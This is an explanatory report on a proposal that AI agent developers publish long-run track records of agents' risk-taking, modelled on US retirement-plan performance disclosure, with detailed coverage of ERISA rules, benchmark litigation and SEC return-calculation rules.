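# Track-record reports for AI agents, modelled on retirement-plan and fund performance disclosure

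## The proposal and the ideas behind it

A track-record report for an AI agent is a public account of the outcomes the agent has produced for its users over a stated period, presented so that people can compare agents before choosing one. The idea comes from finance. People who run workplace retirement plans in the United States must show members the past returns of each investment on offer, alongside a market index and the other choices. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) proposed that developers of AI agents work toward something similar. They wrote the paper for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with a grant from OpenAI, which develops AI agents. The reporting proposal grew out of their main subject, which was how much risk an agent should take when acting for someone else.

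An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user with little supervision, such as booking travel or investing money. A chatbot mostly supplies information and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent takes the action itself. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) traces the longer history of software that acts for people through ad blockers, recommender systems, spam filters and robo-advisers (automated investment services), but each of those did one narrow job.

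A consumer example from late September 2026 is Lola, a travel assistant backed by Booking.com. It can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). The user searches, compares prices and pays within one conversation. The basic version is free. 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026) lists booking errors and inaccurate confirmations among the weaknesses Lola shares with other agents.

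Even an agent that makes no errors has to choose without knowing how things will turn out. When it books a trip, the cheapest fare may be non-refundable, and a short connection saves an hour on most days but leads to a night in an airport hotel on a few. A traveller who lets an agent book the trip also lets it decide which of these risks to take, and two travellers who want the same trip may want it to decide differently.

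### Risk attitude

Clatterbuck and colleagues explain the difference with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at Restaurant A, a fashionable new place that takes no reservations, more than twice as highly as dinner at Restaurant B, a mediocre old one that does. Both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are certain of getting one at B. Nate tries A, while Kate goes to B. They have the same tastes and beliefs about the odds, so they must differ in how much they mind the possible loss.

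Decision theorists describe such choices with utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might bring, with each one weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ u(a | Sᵢ) × p(Sᵢ)

The sum is over the possible states of the world Sᵢ, u is the utility of doing a in that state, and p is the state's probability. Suppose that dinner at B is worth 10 to both diners, dinner at A is worth 22, and a failed attempt at A is worth nothing. Trying A then has an expected utility of 11, compared with 10 for B. Someone who cared only about the average would side with Nate and try A. Kate prefers B because it is certain, even though its average is slightly lower.

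Two options can have the same average and differ enormously in everything else. Consider two bets on a fair coin, with the payoffs in units of utility:

- Bet A: heads wins 10, tails loses 1.
- Bet B: heads wins 1,000,010, tails loses 1,000,001.

Both bets have an expected utility of 4.5, since that is the value of both (10 − 1)/2 and (1,000,010 − 1,000,001)/2. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 5.5 for Bet A and about a million for Bet B. Almost everyone prefers one bet to the other, but anyone who looks only at expected utility has to be indifferent between them.

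A risk attitude is how much weight a decision-maker gives to bad outcomes and to the spread of outcomes, beyond the average. A risk-neutral person considers only the average, a risk-averse person will accept a lower average to avoid bad outcomes or spread, and a risk-seeking person will accept a lower average for the chance of a big win. Some people mainly dislike unknown odds, and others disregard very unlikely outcomes altogether. Clatterbuck and colleagues concentrate on the wish to avoid the worst results, which economists have studied most. It is also common, with between 56% and 81% of participants risk averse in the lottery experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury that they cite.

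The software may have its own attitude to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes tests in which language models, which underlie most current agents, steered a drone, triaged patients and allocated investments under uncertainty. It argues that some of them have stable risk attitudes. If so, even a user who has never thought about risk gets an agent with some attitude to it, and would benefit from knowing what that attitude is.

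### Off-the-shelf agents and proxy agents

Whether an agent should share its user's attitude to risk depends on why that attitude matters to the user. A cautious saver might learn that her financial adviser put her retirement money into a very risky bet, which paid off and left her with slightly more than safer investments would have. She has lost nothing if she was cautious only to make sure she ended up with enough money. But if she objects to the gamble itself, the adviser has deprived her of something she valued, and the good result does not restore it.

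Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of an AI agent, one for each answer. An off-the-shelf agent is a tool that many users share, and its developer sets its risk profile (the level of risk it takes). A proxy agent represents one user and should take the risks that user would take.

| | Off-the-shelf agent | Proxy agent |
|---|---|---|
| What risk attitudes are for | Getting good outcomes | Part of what the user values |
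| Where good outcomes come from | Best practice and study of what works | Acting as the user would act |
| How the user controls it | By choosing from a menu of agents | By having it fitted to her |
| How the user predicts it | From its track record | From knowing herself, and from the quality of the fit |

For an off-the-shelf agent, the last two rows depend on each other. Choosing from a menu gives a user control only if she can tell the options apart, and she learns little from a label such as "cautious" or "moderate" until she knows what happened to people who picked that option.

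The menu that Clatterbuck and colleagues have in mind resembles a table from the broker Charles Schwab that shows the hypothetical performance of three model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. The conservative portfolio has an annual return of 8.1% and a maximum loss of 14.0%, compared with 10.0% and 44.4% for the aggressive one. An inexperienced investor can see that the higher return comes with a larger maximum loss. The experts who drew up the menu also left out any portfolio made up entirely of stocks or entirely of bonds. A weakness of the comparison is that the figures describe model portfolios, not what any customer earned.

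The case for a proxy agent is clearest when the agent speaks for its user. An agent that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name misrepresents that person if it takes risks they would never take. Many designs lie between the proxy and off-the-shelf models. A developer might fit an agent to its user but rule out reckless settings, or start everyone on the same default and adjust it only partway toward each user's own attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean toward the off-the-shelf model, partly because existing methods measure personal risk attitudes poorly and partly because some users would want an agent that behaves recklessly.

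They also doubt that closely matching a user's choices always serves the user. Someone who picks the safe option for every investment will very probably retire with much less than someone who held a mixed portfolio, even if she was being careful in order to secure a comfortable retirement. An agent that copied each of her choices would match her closely but leave her poorer, and only a record of outcomes over many years would show this.

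### Trust, negligence and shared responsibility

The argument for publishing such records starts from a distinction between trusting something and merely relying on it. According to a well-known story, Immanuel Kant kept such a regular schedule that people could set their clocks by him. A neighbour who did so, and who missed a meeting on the day Kant changed his routine, could be disappointed but could hardly feel betrayed, because Kant did not know that anyone was counting on him. But someone who misses a meeting because a scheduling app failed can reasonably feel betrayed, because the company offered the app for people to count on.

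Clatterbuck and colleagues take three conditions for being trustworthy from the philosopher Karen Jones. The first is competence at the task. The second is motivation, which means treating the other person's reliance as a reason to do the task. The third is evidence, which means willingly and reliably signalling that competence and motivation.

Competence depends on the user as well as the task. An agent that reliably finds cheap fares with tight connections is a competent travel agent for Nate but a bad one for Kate. Motivation is harder to apply because it is unclear whether software has any. Clatterbuck and colleagues instead ask whether the developer has set up the people and procedures around the agent to respond to the fact that users depend on it. Their first suggestion for providing evidence is transparency about track records.

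A track record is better evidence of competence than of motivation. A travel agent with very few missed flights might still steer its users toward hotels that pay the developer a commission, which a table of missed flights would not show. Some of the other proposed signals give more evidence of motivation. The agent could tell the user when a decision has turned out badly and how likely that outcome had been, then ask whether she wants more decisions of that kind. The developer could submit to third-party audits and protect employees who criticise it openly. It could also state which legal risks it will bear, as Google did when it promised to take responsibility for copyright claims against users of its Duet AI tool.

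A separate argument rests on the duty of care that manufacturers owe their customers. A person who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, and one who has never had the brakes checked is negligent. Developers of agents can also be reckless or negligent. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that, to avoid negligence, developers must test an agent extensively before release, at different levels of risk sensitivity and over short and long runs, with a clear analysis of the trade-offs for users. They should then make the results readily available to users. After testing, a developer still has to defend the level of risk, because it can no longer plead ignorance of how often its agent loses people's money.

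A user who makes an informed choice of risk profile takes on part of the responsibility for the risk. This eases the developer's problem but does not remove it. A responsible developer might still decline to offer an investment agent that put everything into lottery tickets, even though anyone could understand its record. Users also cannot accept risks on behalf of strangers. If a user picks a self-driving car that speeds in order to arrive on time, other people on the road bear much of the danger without having agreed to it.

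It matters a great deal whether the choice was informed, and Clatterbuck and colleagues draw their main warning from a fatal accident. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. The test driver believed that an automatic braking system was active, but Uber had disabled it. The car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who later accepted a plea deal. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that she had enough support to bear the moral responsibility that the law placed on her. They conclude that a user's approval counts as endorsement only if she has adequate access to what the AI is doing and why, and enough attention to take it in. By the same standard, a developer that sold a "bold" agent without usable figures would be passing blame to its customers without sharing what it knew.

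### What the authors propose

In a short proposal, Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a menu of travel assistants ranging from very risk-averse to risk-neutral. Developers would test the assistants in simulations or with trial users and describe them with figures such as the percentage of flights missed. As a helpful model, the proposal cites the disclosure rules under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the US law on workplace retirement plans. Clatterbuck and colleagues call such long-run track-record information for agents with various risk profiles "something for developers to aim toward".

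So the proposal is a goal for companies to adopt voluntarily, with no call for a law to compel them. It is meant to let people compare agents, which requires companies to report in the same way. It also focuses on long-run results, for a reason the paper explains through repeated bets. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would be more willing to accept a hundred such tosses, because gains and losses settle toward their average over many tosses. An agent also makes the same sort of decision repeatedly, and a handful of its results would mostly reflect luck.

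Track records will be thin when agents first reach the market. This kind of reporting will be possible for off-the-shelf agents with preset risk profiles but "less available" for proxy agents, each of which is fitted to a single person. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave the practical design open. They set no minimum length for a record and assign nobody to check it, although a little later they recommend audits to back up promises of transparency.

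### From track records to risk profiles

Clatterbuck returned to the subject in November 2026, again with colleagues at Rethink Priorities, so the newer work continues the 2024 report and is not an independent assessment of it. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 report for the claim that an agent serves its user badly when it is too risky or too cautious, and offers measured risk profiles to help people select models.

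In their basic test, a model chooses between a gamble, with even chances of 20 tokens or nothing, and a sure number of tokens. The researchers vary the sure amount to find the point at which the model switches. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5 on their scale, and a cautious one switches at a lower number. Some models are more cautious when the tokens are for a human. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 for itself and at 7.98 for a human, and Kimi K3 had a larger drop, from 9.60 to 7.76. Others make no distinction, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which switched at 9.50 whether the tokens were for itself, another AI or a human.

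Mikaelson and colleagues use these choices and a set of realistic scenarios to describe each model by its average level of caution, how much the setting changes its behaviour, and whether it switches abruptly or gradually. Most of the newer models came out close to risk neutral, with Claude Opus 5 the clear exception. One scenario, about schoolteachers' pension savings, made even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly cautious. The general pattern is a problem for developers who hope to offer a menu of agents, because most people are risk averse and few models behave cautiously unprompted.

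A profile of this kind records what a model picks in a described situation. The choices are hypothetical, so the profile contains no outcomes, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what a model does when it works as an agent. In their own results, Claude Sonnet 5 was more cautious when the stakes were higher. It gave up about 10% of a gamble's expected value for certainty when that value was $10, and about 24% when it was $10 million. A saver who tested such an agent with a small sum and then handed over her retirement account would get a more cautious agent than the one she had tested.

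## What a US retirement plan must show its members

Clatterbuck and colleagues took as a model the disclosure rules under ERISA, a law that applies to benefit plans run by private employers. These employers don't have to offer a retirement plan, but any that do must follow the law. ERISA covers about 837,000 retirement plans with more than $12 trillion in assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026).

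In a 401(k) or similar plan, each member has an individual account. The member, the employer or both pay into it, and the member usually decides how to invest the money, choosing from a menu of investment options. Most of these are funds that pool many people's savings. The plan's fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, select the options. ERISA requires them to act prudently and solely in the members' interest.

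### Who gets the information, and when

The disclosure rule is 29 CFR 2550.404a-5, *Fiduciary requirements for disclosure in participant-directed individual account plans*. The Department of Labor issued it in 2010, and it applies to plan years beginning on or after November 1, 2011. The plan administrator, often the employer, must make the required disclosures to every member who has the right to direct the investments in an account, and to any beneficiary with the same right, such as a widow who has inherited an account. The rule does not cover two simplified types of plan that employers build on individual retirement accounts.

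The administrator must give a member the information by the date she can first choose investments, and "at least annually" after that, which the rule defines as at least once in any 14-month period. The administrator may give a new member the most recent annual disclosure. The performance figures stop at the end of the last complete calendar year, so someone who joins in November may be choosing on figures that are more than ten months old.

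The administrator must also explain how the plan as a whole works, including how to give investment instructions, what limits apply to moving money, and whether the plan has a brokerage window, which lets members buy investments that are not on the menu. About a quarter of plans have one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor’s Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties* (2026). Investments bought through the window fall outside the definition of a plan investment option, so the administrator does not have to give members a performance record for them.

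The administrator must also explain the charges for running the plan, such as legal and recordkeeping costs, and the charges for services that only some members use, such as processing a loan. It must normally tell members about any change to this information 30 to 90 days in advance. At least once a quarter, each member gets a statement of the dollars actually taken from her account for these charges. The performance figures, by contrast, describe the fund, and may differ from what she earned if she moved money in or out of it.

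### What the rule requires for each option

Most options, such as stock and bond funds, have no fixed return. For each of these, the administrator must give the name, the type of investment and the average annual total return over the last 1, 5 and 10 calendar years. That return is the constant yearly rate at which the starting investment would have grown to its final value, including income. Federal securities forms set out the calculation. For an option less than ten years old, the administrator gives the return since it began. The administrator must also state that past performance does not necessarily indicate future performance.

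The administrator must show the option's returns next to those of an appropriate broad-based market index over the same periods. An index tracks the combined value of a large group of investments, such as the shares of large US companies. No affiliate of the fund's issuer, investment adviser or principal underwriter may run the index, unless the index is widely recognised and used. Without this condition, a fund company could compare its fund with an index of its own that is easy to beat.

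Under the rule, the administrator must show a fund's yearly operating costs both as a percentage of the money invested (the expense ratio) and in dollars on a $1,000 investment, assuming no returns, so 0.60% becomes $6. Both figures are calculated before any discounts from the fund company. The administrator must separately list charges taken directly from a member's investment, such as sales commissions, and any restrictions on buying or selling. The administrator must also state that fees are only one factor in a decision and that over time they can substantially reduce the growth of an account.

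The plan must also give a web address for each option where members can find its goals, main strategies, main risks, fees and portfolio turnover (the share of its holdings it replaces in a year). The performance figures there must be no more than a quarter out of date. The plan must provide a glossary of investment terms or a link to one. Members can also ask for longer documents, including prospectuses and lists of certain funds' holdings.

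The rule requires much less information about risk than about return. It requires a description of the main risks at the web address, but the chart need not show an option's worst loss or how much its results vary from year to year. Administrators may add such figures if they are accurate and not misleading. The broker's table that Clatterbuck and colleagues used to illustrate a menu of risk profiles included a maximum loss. A chart for AI agents that included only what the ERISA rule requires would omit this number, which best distinguishes a cautious agent from a bold one.

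Some products require different disclosures. For an investment with a fixed return, the administrator gives the rate and the term, but no index for comparison. If the issuer can change the rate, the administrator must also give the current rate, any guaranteed minimum and a warning that the rate may change. For an annuity, which pays a regular income in retirement, the administrator explains what determines the price and that the guarantee depends on the insurer's financial strength. For the employer's own stock, the administrator explains why a diversified portfolio matters instead of giving the usual description of strategies and risks.

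### The chart and the people responsible for it

The administrator must present all this in a chart or similar format that makes the options easy to compare. The administrator must also display the date prominently and tell members whom to contact and how to get free paper copies of the online material. An appendix to the rule contains a model chart, and an administrator who fills it in accurately for every option on the menu automatically satisfies the requirement for a comparative format.

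The chart's wording must be "calculated to be understood by the average plan participant", but the rule does not require anyone to test whether members understand it.

Few employers could calculate the returns of a dozen funds themselves. The rule lets them use figures from the fund companies and the plan's service providers, and an administrator who relies on those figures reasonably and in good faith is not liable if they are wrong or incomplete. This makes the chart practical for small employers, but its accuracy depends on the companies that supply the figures and on those companies' regulators. The rule does not provide for a separate audit of the chart. Fiduciaries who publish a chart must still choose the options prudently and monitor them.

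Some investments that were not registered as mutual funds lacked the expense records needed to calculate 5- and 10-year returns. For plan years beginning before October 2021, the Department also let administrators use a reasonable estimate of past expenses or the most recently reported figure, as long as they told members how they had calculated the returns.

### Reading a filled-in chart

The chart below shows results for three options to December 31, 2025. The options and index returns are invented. A real chart would also include the web addresses, warnings and contact details.

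| Option or index | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years, or life if shorter | Yearly expenses | Cost per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stock Index Fund** (large US companies) | 12.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 0.05% | $0.50 |
| Index of large US companies | 12.1% | 10.1% | 9.1% | | |
| **Bond Fund** (US bonds) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.40% | $4.00 |
| US bond index | 4.3% | 1.4% | 2.4% | | |
| **2050 Target-Date Fund** (stocks and bonds) | 10.2% | 8.0% | 8.6% since January 2019 | 0.60% | $6.00 |
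| Index of large US companies | 12.1% | 10.1% | 10.8% since January 2019 | | |

A member in her early forties with $50,000 to invest will probably look first at the long-run returns. Over ten years, $10,000 would have grown to about $23,700 in the stock fund and about $12,200 in the bond fund. The target-date fund's 8.6% a year looks close to the stock fund's 9.0%, but it covers only the last seven years. The index of large US companies returned 10.8% a year over those seven years and 9.1% over the full ten, so including the three weaker earlier years would probably have lowered the target-date fund's average.

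The fee columns are easier to use. On her $50,000, a year's expenses would come to about $25 in the stock fund, $200 in the bond fund and $300 in the target-date fund. The returns already account for these expenses, so subtracting them would count them twice. An index has no expenses, so even a well-run fund that copies one will usually return slightly less. The stock fund trails its index by 0.1 percentage points in every period. The bond fund trails its index by 0.3 or 0.4 points, which is roughly its fee.

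A member cannot tell from the chart how much the fund's returns varied from year to year. The stock fund's five-year return of 10.0% could have come from four years of about 9.5% followed by the final year's 12%. It could also have come from a 25% loss, then three gains of about 24% and the same final 12%. Either way, $10,000 becomes about $16,100 after five years and the chart shows 10.0%. But in the second case, a member who had to take her money out just after the loss would have received only $7,500.

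The target-date fund appears to have done badly, since it trails its index by about two points in each period. A member who trusted the chart might well reject the fund.

### Funds that fit no single index

Much of that gap comes from the choice of index. A target-date fund holds a mixture of investments and becomes more conservative as a chosen retirement year approaches. Suppose that the 2050 fund started 2025 with 80% of its money in stocks and 20% in bonds. A benchmark with the same mixture would have returned:

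0.8 × 12.1% + 0.2 × 4.3% = 10.5%

The fund earned 10.2%, which was 0.3 points less than this blended benchmark and 1.9 points less than the stock index. The 1.9-point gap is what the member gave up in 2025 by holding this fund instead of large US stocks, and the 0.3-point gap is a fairer measure of how well the managers ran the mixture they had promised. If stocks had fallen sharply, comparing the fund with a stock index would have made it look better than it should.

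*SECURE 2.0 Act*, by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, describes the existing rule as inadequate for target-date funds. Congress addressed this problem in 2022 in Section 318 of the SECURE 2.0 Act, a law on retirement saving. The section directs the Department of Labor to let administrators use as a benchmark a blend of broad-based indexes, weighted in proportion to the fund's holdings (*What past performance benchmarks do 404a-5 disclosures use for target date funds*).

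The Department has been slow to carry this out. In October 2025, Gulia pointed out in *What benchmark do you use for a target year fund* that it had neither made nor proposed such a rule. As of July 21, 2026, the text in the Code of Federal Regulations had not changed since 2015 and still required a broad-based index. Other parts of the law were also awaiting guidance. PLANSPONSOR's *Fiduciary Rules Top DOL’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* lists outstanding SECURE 2.0 guidance among the main items on the Department's agenda. Meanwhile, an administrator can print a blended benchmark next to the required index as extra information.

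The rule also lacks special provisions for target-date funds. The paragraph headed "Target date or similar funds" contains only the word "[Reserved]", a placeholder for text the Department has not yet written. The rule does not specifically require the chart to show how a fund's mix of investments will change as the target year approaches. This is a serious omission, because most of these plans offer target-date funds and many use them as the default for members who make no choice.

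### How fiduciaries choose the menu

The plan's fiduciaries choose which investment options appear on the chart before members see it. The Department of Labor (2026) proposed a rule for making that choice in March 2026. The proposal followed an August 2025 executive order meant to give savers easier access to "alternative" assets, such as cryptocurrency and private equity (stakes in companies that do not trade on a stock exchange). But the proposed rule covers every kind of option, including ordinary stock and bond funds.

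The proposal offers fiduciaries a safe harbor, which is legal protection for following a set procedure. They must consider six factors: performance, fees, liquidity (how easily an investment turns into cash), valuation, benchmarks and complexity. Courts applying ERISA already judge fiduciaries mainly on how they reached a decision and do not treat a bad result as proof of a bad decision.

To judge performance under the proposal, a fiduciary would compare an option's expected returns, after fees and adjusted for risk, with those of a reasonable number of similar options over a period that suits the plan's members. In one example, a fiduciary prudently picks a set of target-date funds with lower expected returns than a competing set because it also has lower risk. In another, the fiduciary looks at results over 1, 3, 5 and 10 years and relies most heavily on the ten-year figures. A member with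 only the standard chart could follow the second example fairly well but would struggle with the first, because the chart has no measure of risk.

The proposal is also stricter about comparisons than the disclosure rule. It requires a "meaningful benchmark" with "similar mandates, strategies, objectives, and risks" to the option. For a target-date fund, a blend of indexes in the fund's own proportions can meet this standard, but an index of large US companies does not if a closer match is available. The fiduciaries who put the invented 2050 fund on the menu would therefore compare its 10.2% return with about 10.5%, while the member deciding whether to buy it would see a comparison with 12.1%.

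A new option has no track record, so the proposal lets a fiduciary estimate its expected returns from the record of another investment with similar strategies and risks. The fiduciary cannot also use that other investment as the benchmark, because that would mean comparing it with itself. A developer launching a new AI agent could likewise use an older agent's record, although the developer might have more trouble than a fiduciary in showing that the two are similar enough.

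The accuracy of performance figures also depends on the asset values used to calculate them. Shares on a public exchange have a market price every trading day, but someone has to estimate the value of a private company. For assets without a market price, the proposal accepts valuations made at least quarterly through an independent, conflict-free process that follows recognised accounting standards. In the proposal's example of a process that fails this test, a fund buys assets from another fund under the same manager, and the fiduciary lets the manager use its own valuation method with inputs from its affiliates.

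The Department issued the final rule on December 8, 2026, after receiving more than 47,000 comments. *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Department kept the six factors but made several revisions in response to critics who had called the draft a box-ticking exercise. A fiduciary must now make a reasonable judgment and act in accordance with the analysis. The Department dropped a statement that fiduciaries who followed the procedure would be "presumed" prudent, though their judgment is still "entitled to deference". It also moved the detailed examples out of the regulation because commenters feared that people suing a plan would treat them as a checklist. The rule takes effect 65 days after publication and does not apply to past decisions.

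Opponents had argued that the safe harbor would weaken ERISA's protections and move savings into assets that are less regulated and harder to value. They also argued that lawsuits had helped to lower plan fees. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Trump finalizes private equity bailout using workers’ 401(k)s* (2026) describes the rule as a rescue for a struggling industry at savers' expense. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds DOL Final Rule on Retirement Plan Investments* (2026) welcomes the rule and praises its neutrality between types of asset. Almazora notes that three senior members of Congress asked for an investigation after Bloomberg News reported that nearly 12,000 comments supporting the rule might be fabricated.

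Valuation is the most important concern for a track record. If the estimated value of a private company changes slowly, a fund that holds it will look steadier than it would at market prices, and a fiduciary who adjusts returns for risk will overrate the fund. Independent valuation reduces the danger of deliberately flattering estimates, but it still produces an estimate rather than a market price.

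The rule governs what fiduciaries consider, so members will not automatically see the benchmark used to justify including an option on the menu. A month before the final rule appeared, Rogers (2026) proposed in *The Supreme Court wants a benchmark. Savers should get the numbers* that plans seeking the safe harbor publish a one-page benchmark report for savers. Since the fiduciaries would already have made the comparison, sharing it should take little extra work.

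### Anderson v. Intel

Benchmarks also affect whether members can sue over poor results. In *Anderson v. Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee*, members of Intel's retirement plans accused the people in charge of imprudently putting plan money into hedge funds and private equity. The members said the plans kept these investments even after their returns had fallen behind those of stocks, bonds and other traditional investments.

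A trial court dismissed the case, partly because the workers had not identified a meaningful benchmark, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed. The workers had compared Intel's funds with certain mutual funds and with target-date benchmarks from Dow Jones, S&P and Morningstar. The appeals court rejected these comparisons because those funds and benchmarks were heavily weighted toward stocks, while Intel's funds were designed to reduce risk by holding assets less tied to the stock market. It held that workers who ask a court to infer a bad process from bad returns must compare those returns with the results of meaningfully similar investments, though it did not require a benchmark in every case about imprudence.

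Other appeals courts have disagreed about how much a complaint must contain. The Congressional Research Service describes a case against Wells Fargo in which the Eighth Circuit gave little weight to the better performance of a single Vanguard fund, because a fund with a different strategy can do better even if the original choice was prudent. In a case against the manufacturer Parker-Hannifin, the Sixth Circuit ruled 2–1 that a benchmark can help to show imprudence but is not essential. It also accepted an S&P target-date index as a meaningful comparison.

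The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to decide whether claims based on poor performance need such a benchmark. The workers argue that nothing in ERISA explicitly supports the requirement. According to October Three's *Supreme Court grants certiorari in Intel hedge fund litigation*, they also warn that it would deny any remedy when fiduciaries act so unusually that no close comparison exists. The timing also hurts them, because courts apply the test before workers can demand the plan's internal documents, which might show directly whether the fiduciaries had decided carefully. Law360 reported in April 2026 that AARP, which represents older Americans, and other advocates for savers had sided with the workers.

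Intel responds that ERISA allows plans to differ, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Intel Defends Investment Strategy in ‘Meaningful Benchmark’ Case Before SCOTUS*. A cautious fund will fall behind when stocks do well, and if that alone justified a lawsuit, fiduciaries would have reason to avoid caution. The American Benefits Council, an employers' group, told the Court that underperformance alone should not expose fiduciaries to litigation, according to PLANSPONSOR's *American Benefits Council Urges Supreme Court to Reject ERISA Claims*. PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Backs Intel in 'Meaningful Benchmark' Supreme Court Case* reports that the Labor Department also sided with Intel and cited an example from its own proposed rule.

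The justices heard the case on October 6, 2026 (WKNO, *Supreme Court case could impact how Americans save for retirement*, 2026). Several seemed to favour requiring a meaningful comparison, according to Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit*, but the Court had not ruled by early December. If it sides with Intel, a member who wants to sue over a target-date fund's poor returns will often need a closer comparison than the broad index in her annual chart.

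## How securities rules make performance figures comparable

Members of a retirement plan can compare the returns in their annual chart because fund companies calculate them all the same way. The Department of Labor's rule adopts the before-tax calculation from forms issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. For mutual funds and most exchange-traded funds, the form is the SEC's *Form N-1A*, which a fund company uses to register a fund and to prepare its prospectus, the document that describes the fund to buyers.

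### The return formula

The company finds a fund's average annual total return by solving this equation for T:

P(1 + T)ⁿ = ERV

- P is a hypothetical initial payment of $1,000.
- T is the average annual total return.
- n is the number of years.
- ERV is the ending redeemable value, which is what the investor would receive by cashing in the whole investment at the end of the period.

Suppose $1,000 grows to $1,480 in five years. The average annual return, T, satisfies (1 + T)⁵ = 1.48, so T = 1.48^(1/5) − 1 = 0.0816, or 8.16% a year. Dividing the 48% gain by five would give 9.6%, which is too high because it ignores compounding. At 9.6% a year, $1,000 would have grown to about $1,581.

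The formula also rules out a simple average of yearly returns. A fund that gains 50% in one year and loses 50% in the next has an average return of zero, but $1,000 becomes $1,500 and then $750. With n = 2, T = (750/1,000)^(1/2) − 1 = −0.134, a compound loss of 13.4% a year. The simple average is never lower than the compound rate, and the gap grows as returns become more erratic. The gap is roughly half the variance of the yearly returns, which would be 12.5 percentage points here. If companies could choose their own method, simple averages would overstate returns most for the most volatile funds.

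The form also specifies which costs to include. The company must subtract the largest sales charge from the initial $1,000 and deduct the recurring fees charged to all accounts. It must assume that the investor reinvests all dividends and other payouts, then cashes in everything at the end and pays any exit charges. If the fund that turned $1,000 into $1,480 had charged 5% on entry, the investor would have started with $950 and finished with $1,406, and T would be 7.05%. The retirement rule lets a plan leave out sales charges that the fund company waives for its members, so the same fund's return can correctly be higher in a plan's chart than in its prospectus.

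### How a prospectus shows risk

Unlike the retirement chart, the prospectus must show how returns varied, using a bar chart of the fund's total return in each of the last ten calendar years, or each year since it began if it is younger. Below the chart, the company gives the fund's best and worst quarterly returns in that period. The bar chart would show whether the invented stock fund in the retirement chart had grown steadily or had recovered from a 25% loss.

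The quarterly figures show falls from which a fund recovers within the calendar year. A fund that lost 20% in the first quarter and recovered by December would have a yearly bar near zero but a worst quarter of −20%. Longer declines are harder to see. A fund that lost 10% in each of four consecutive quarters would have a worst quarter of only −10%, although an investor who held it throughout would have lost 34%. If the decline began in July, the chart would split it evenly between two yearly bars.

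Like the retirement chart, the prospectus compares returns over 1, 5 and 10 years with a broad market index, but it shows the fund's returns both before and after tax. The after-tax figures assume the highest federal income tax rates and are irrelevant to people who hold the fund in a 401(k). If the company changes the index, it must explain why and show both the old index and the new one, so it cannot quietly drop a benchmark that the fund keeps failing to beat.

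The bar chart and the table cover only the period after the fund's registration took effect, so a company cannot include results from a private trial. If the fund has changed its investment adviser in the last ten years, the company may, under certain conditions, start the record when the current adviser took over. This avoids crediting the new adviser with someone else's results. The same problem arises when a developer replaces the model inside an AI agent.

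### The SEC's definition of a broad index

In October 2022 the SEC tightened its definition of the index that a fund must use. The index must now represent the "overall applicable domestic or international equity or debt markets, as appropriate". According to the SEC's guide, *Tailored Shareholder Reports*, the definition applies to annual shareholder reports and also affects prospectuses.

The SEC's *Tailored Shareholder Reports Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives examples of indexes that funds can and cannot use. A fund that buys shares in one foreign country can use an index of that country's whole stock market, and an emerging-markets fund can use an emerging-markets index. A fund that holds tax-exempt municipal bonds can use an index of the national municipal bond market, because SEC staff regard that market as distinct. A healthcare fund cannot use an index of healthcare companies,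 and indexes limited to "growth" shares, "value" shares or smaller companies do not qualify.

This prevents a fund company from hiding a poor choice of market behind a narrow benchmark. Suppose the whole stock market returned 12% in a year, healthcare shares 4% and a healthcare fund 5%. The fund looks successful when compared only with a healthcare index, even though its investors would have earned 7 percentage points more in the whole market.

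As with the target-date fund, however, a broad index alone makes the healthcare fund's managers look unskilled, even though they chose better healthcare shares than average. *What the Tailored Shareholder Report Rules Get Right*, from the Investment Company Institute, which represents the fund industry, objects that the new definition of a broad index can mislead investors. Form N-1A lets a fund company add a narrower index next to the broad one but does not require it.

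### The Marketing Rule for investment advisers

Firms that give investment advice or manage clients' money for a fee must follow the SEC's Marketing Rule when they advertise. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), which adopted the rule, bases it on a conflict of interest, because the adviser wants to attract clients and also controls what an advertisement contains and when it appears. The rule replaced a 1961 rule on advertising and a 1979 rule on paid referrals, and advisers had to comply from November 2022. It applies to robo-advisers but not to advertisements for mutual funds.

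Seven general prohibitions apply to every advertisement. For example, an adviser must not make untrue statements, state important facts it cannot substantiate, or promote benefits without treating the risks fairly. More specific rules cover performance figures.

An adviser that shows gross returns (before fees) must show net returns (after fees) with at least equal prominence. Otherwise it could advertise returns that no client received. At 8% a year before fees, $10,000 grows to about $21,600 in ten years. If fees take 1.5 percentage points a year, the client ends up with about $18,800.

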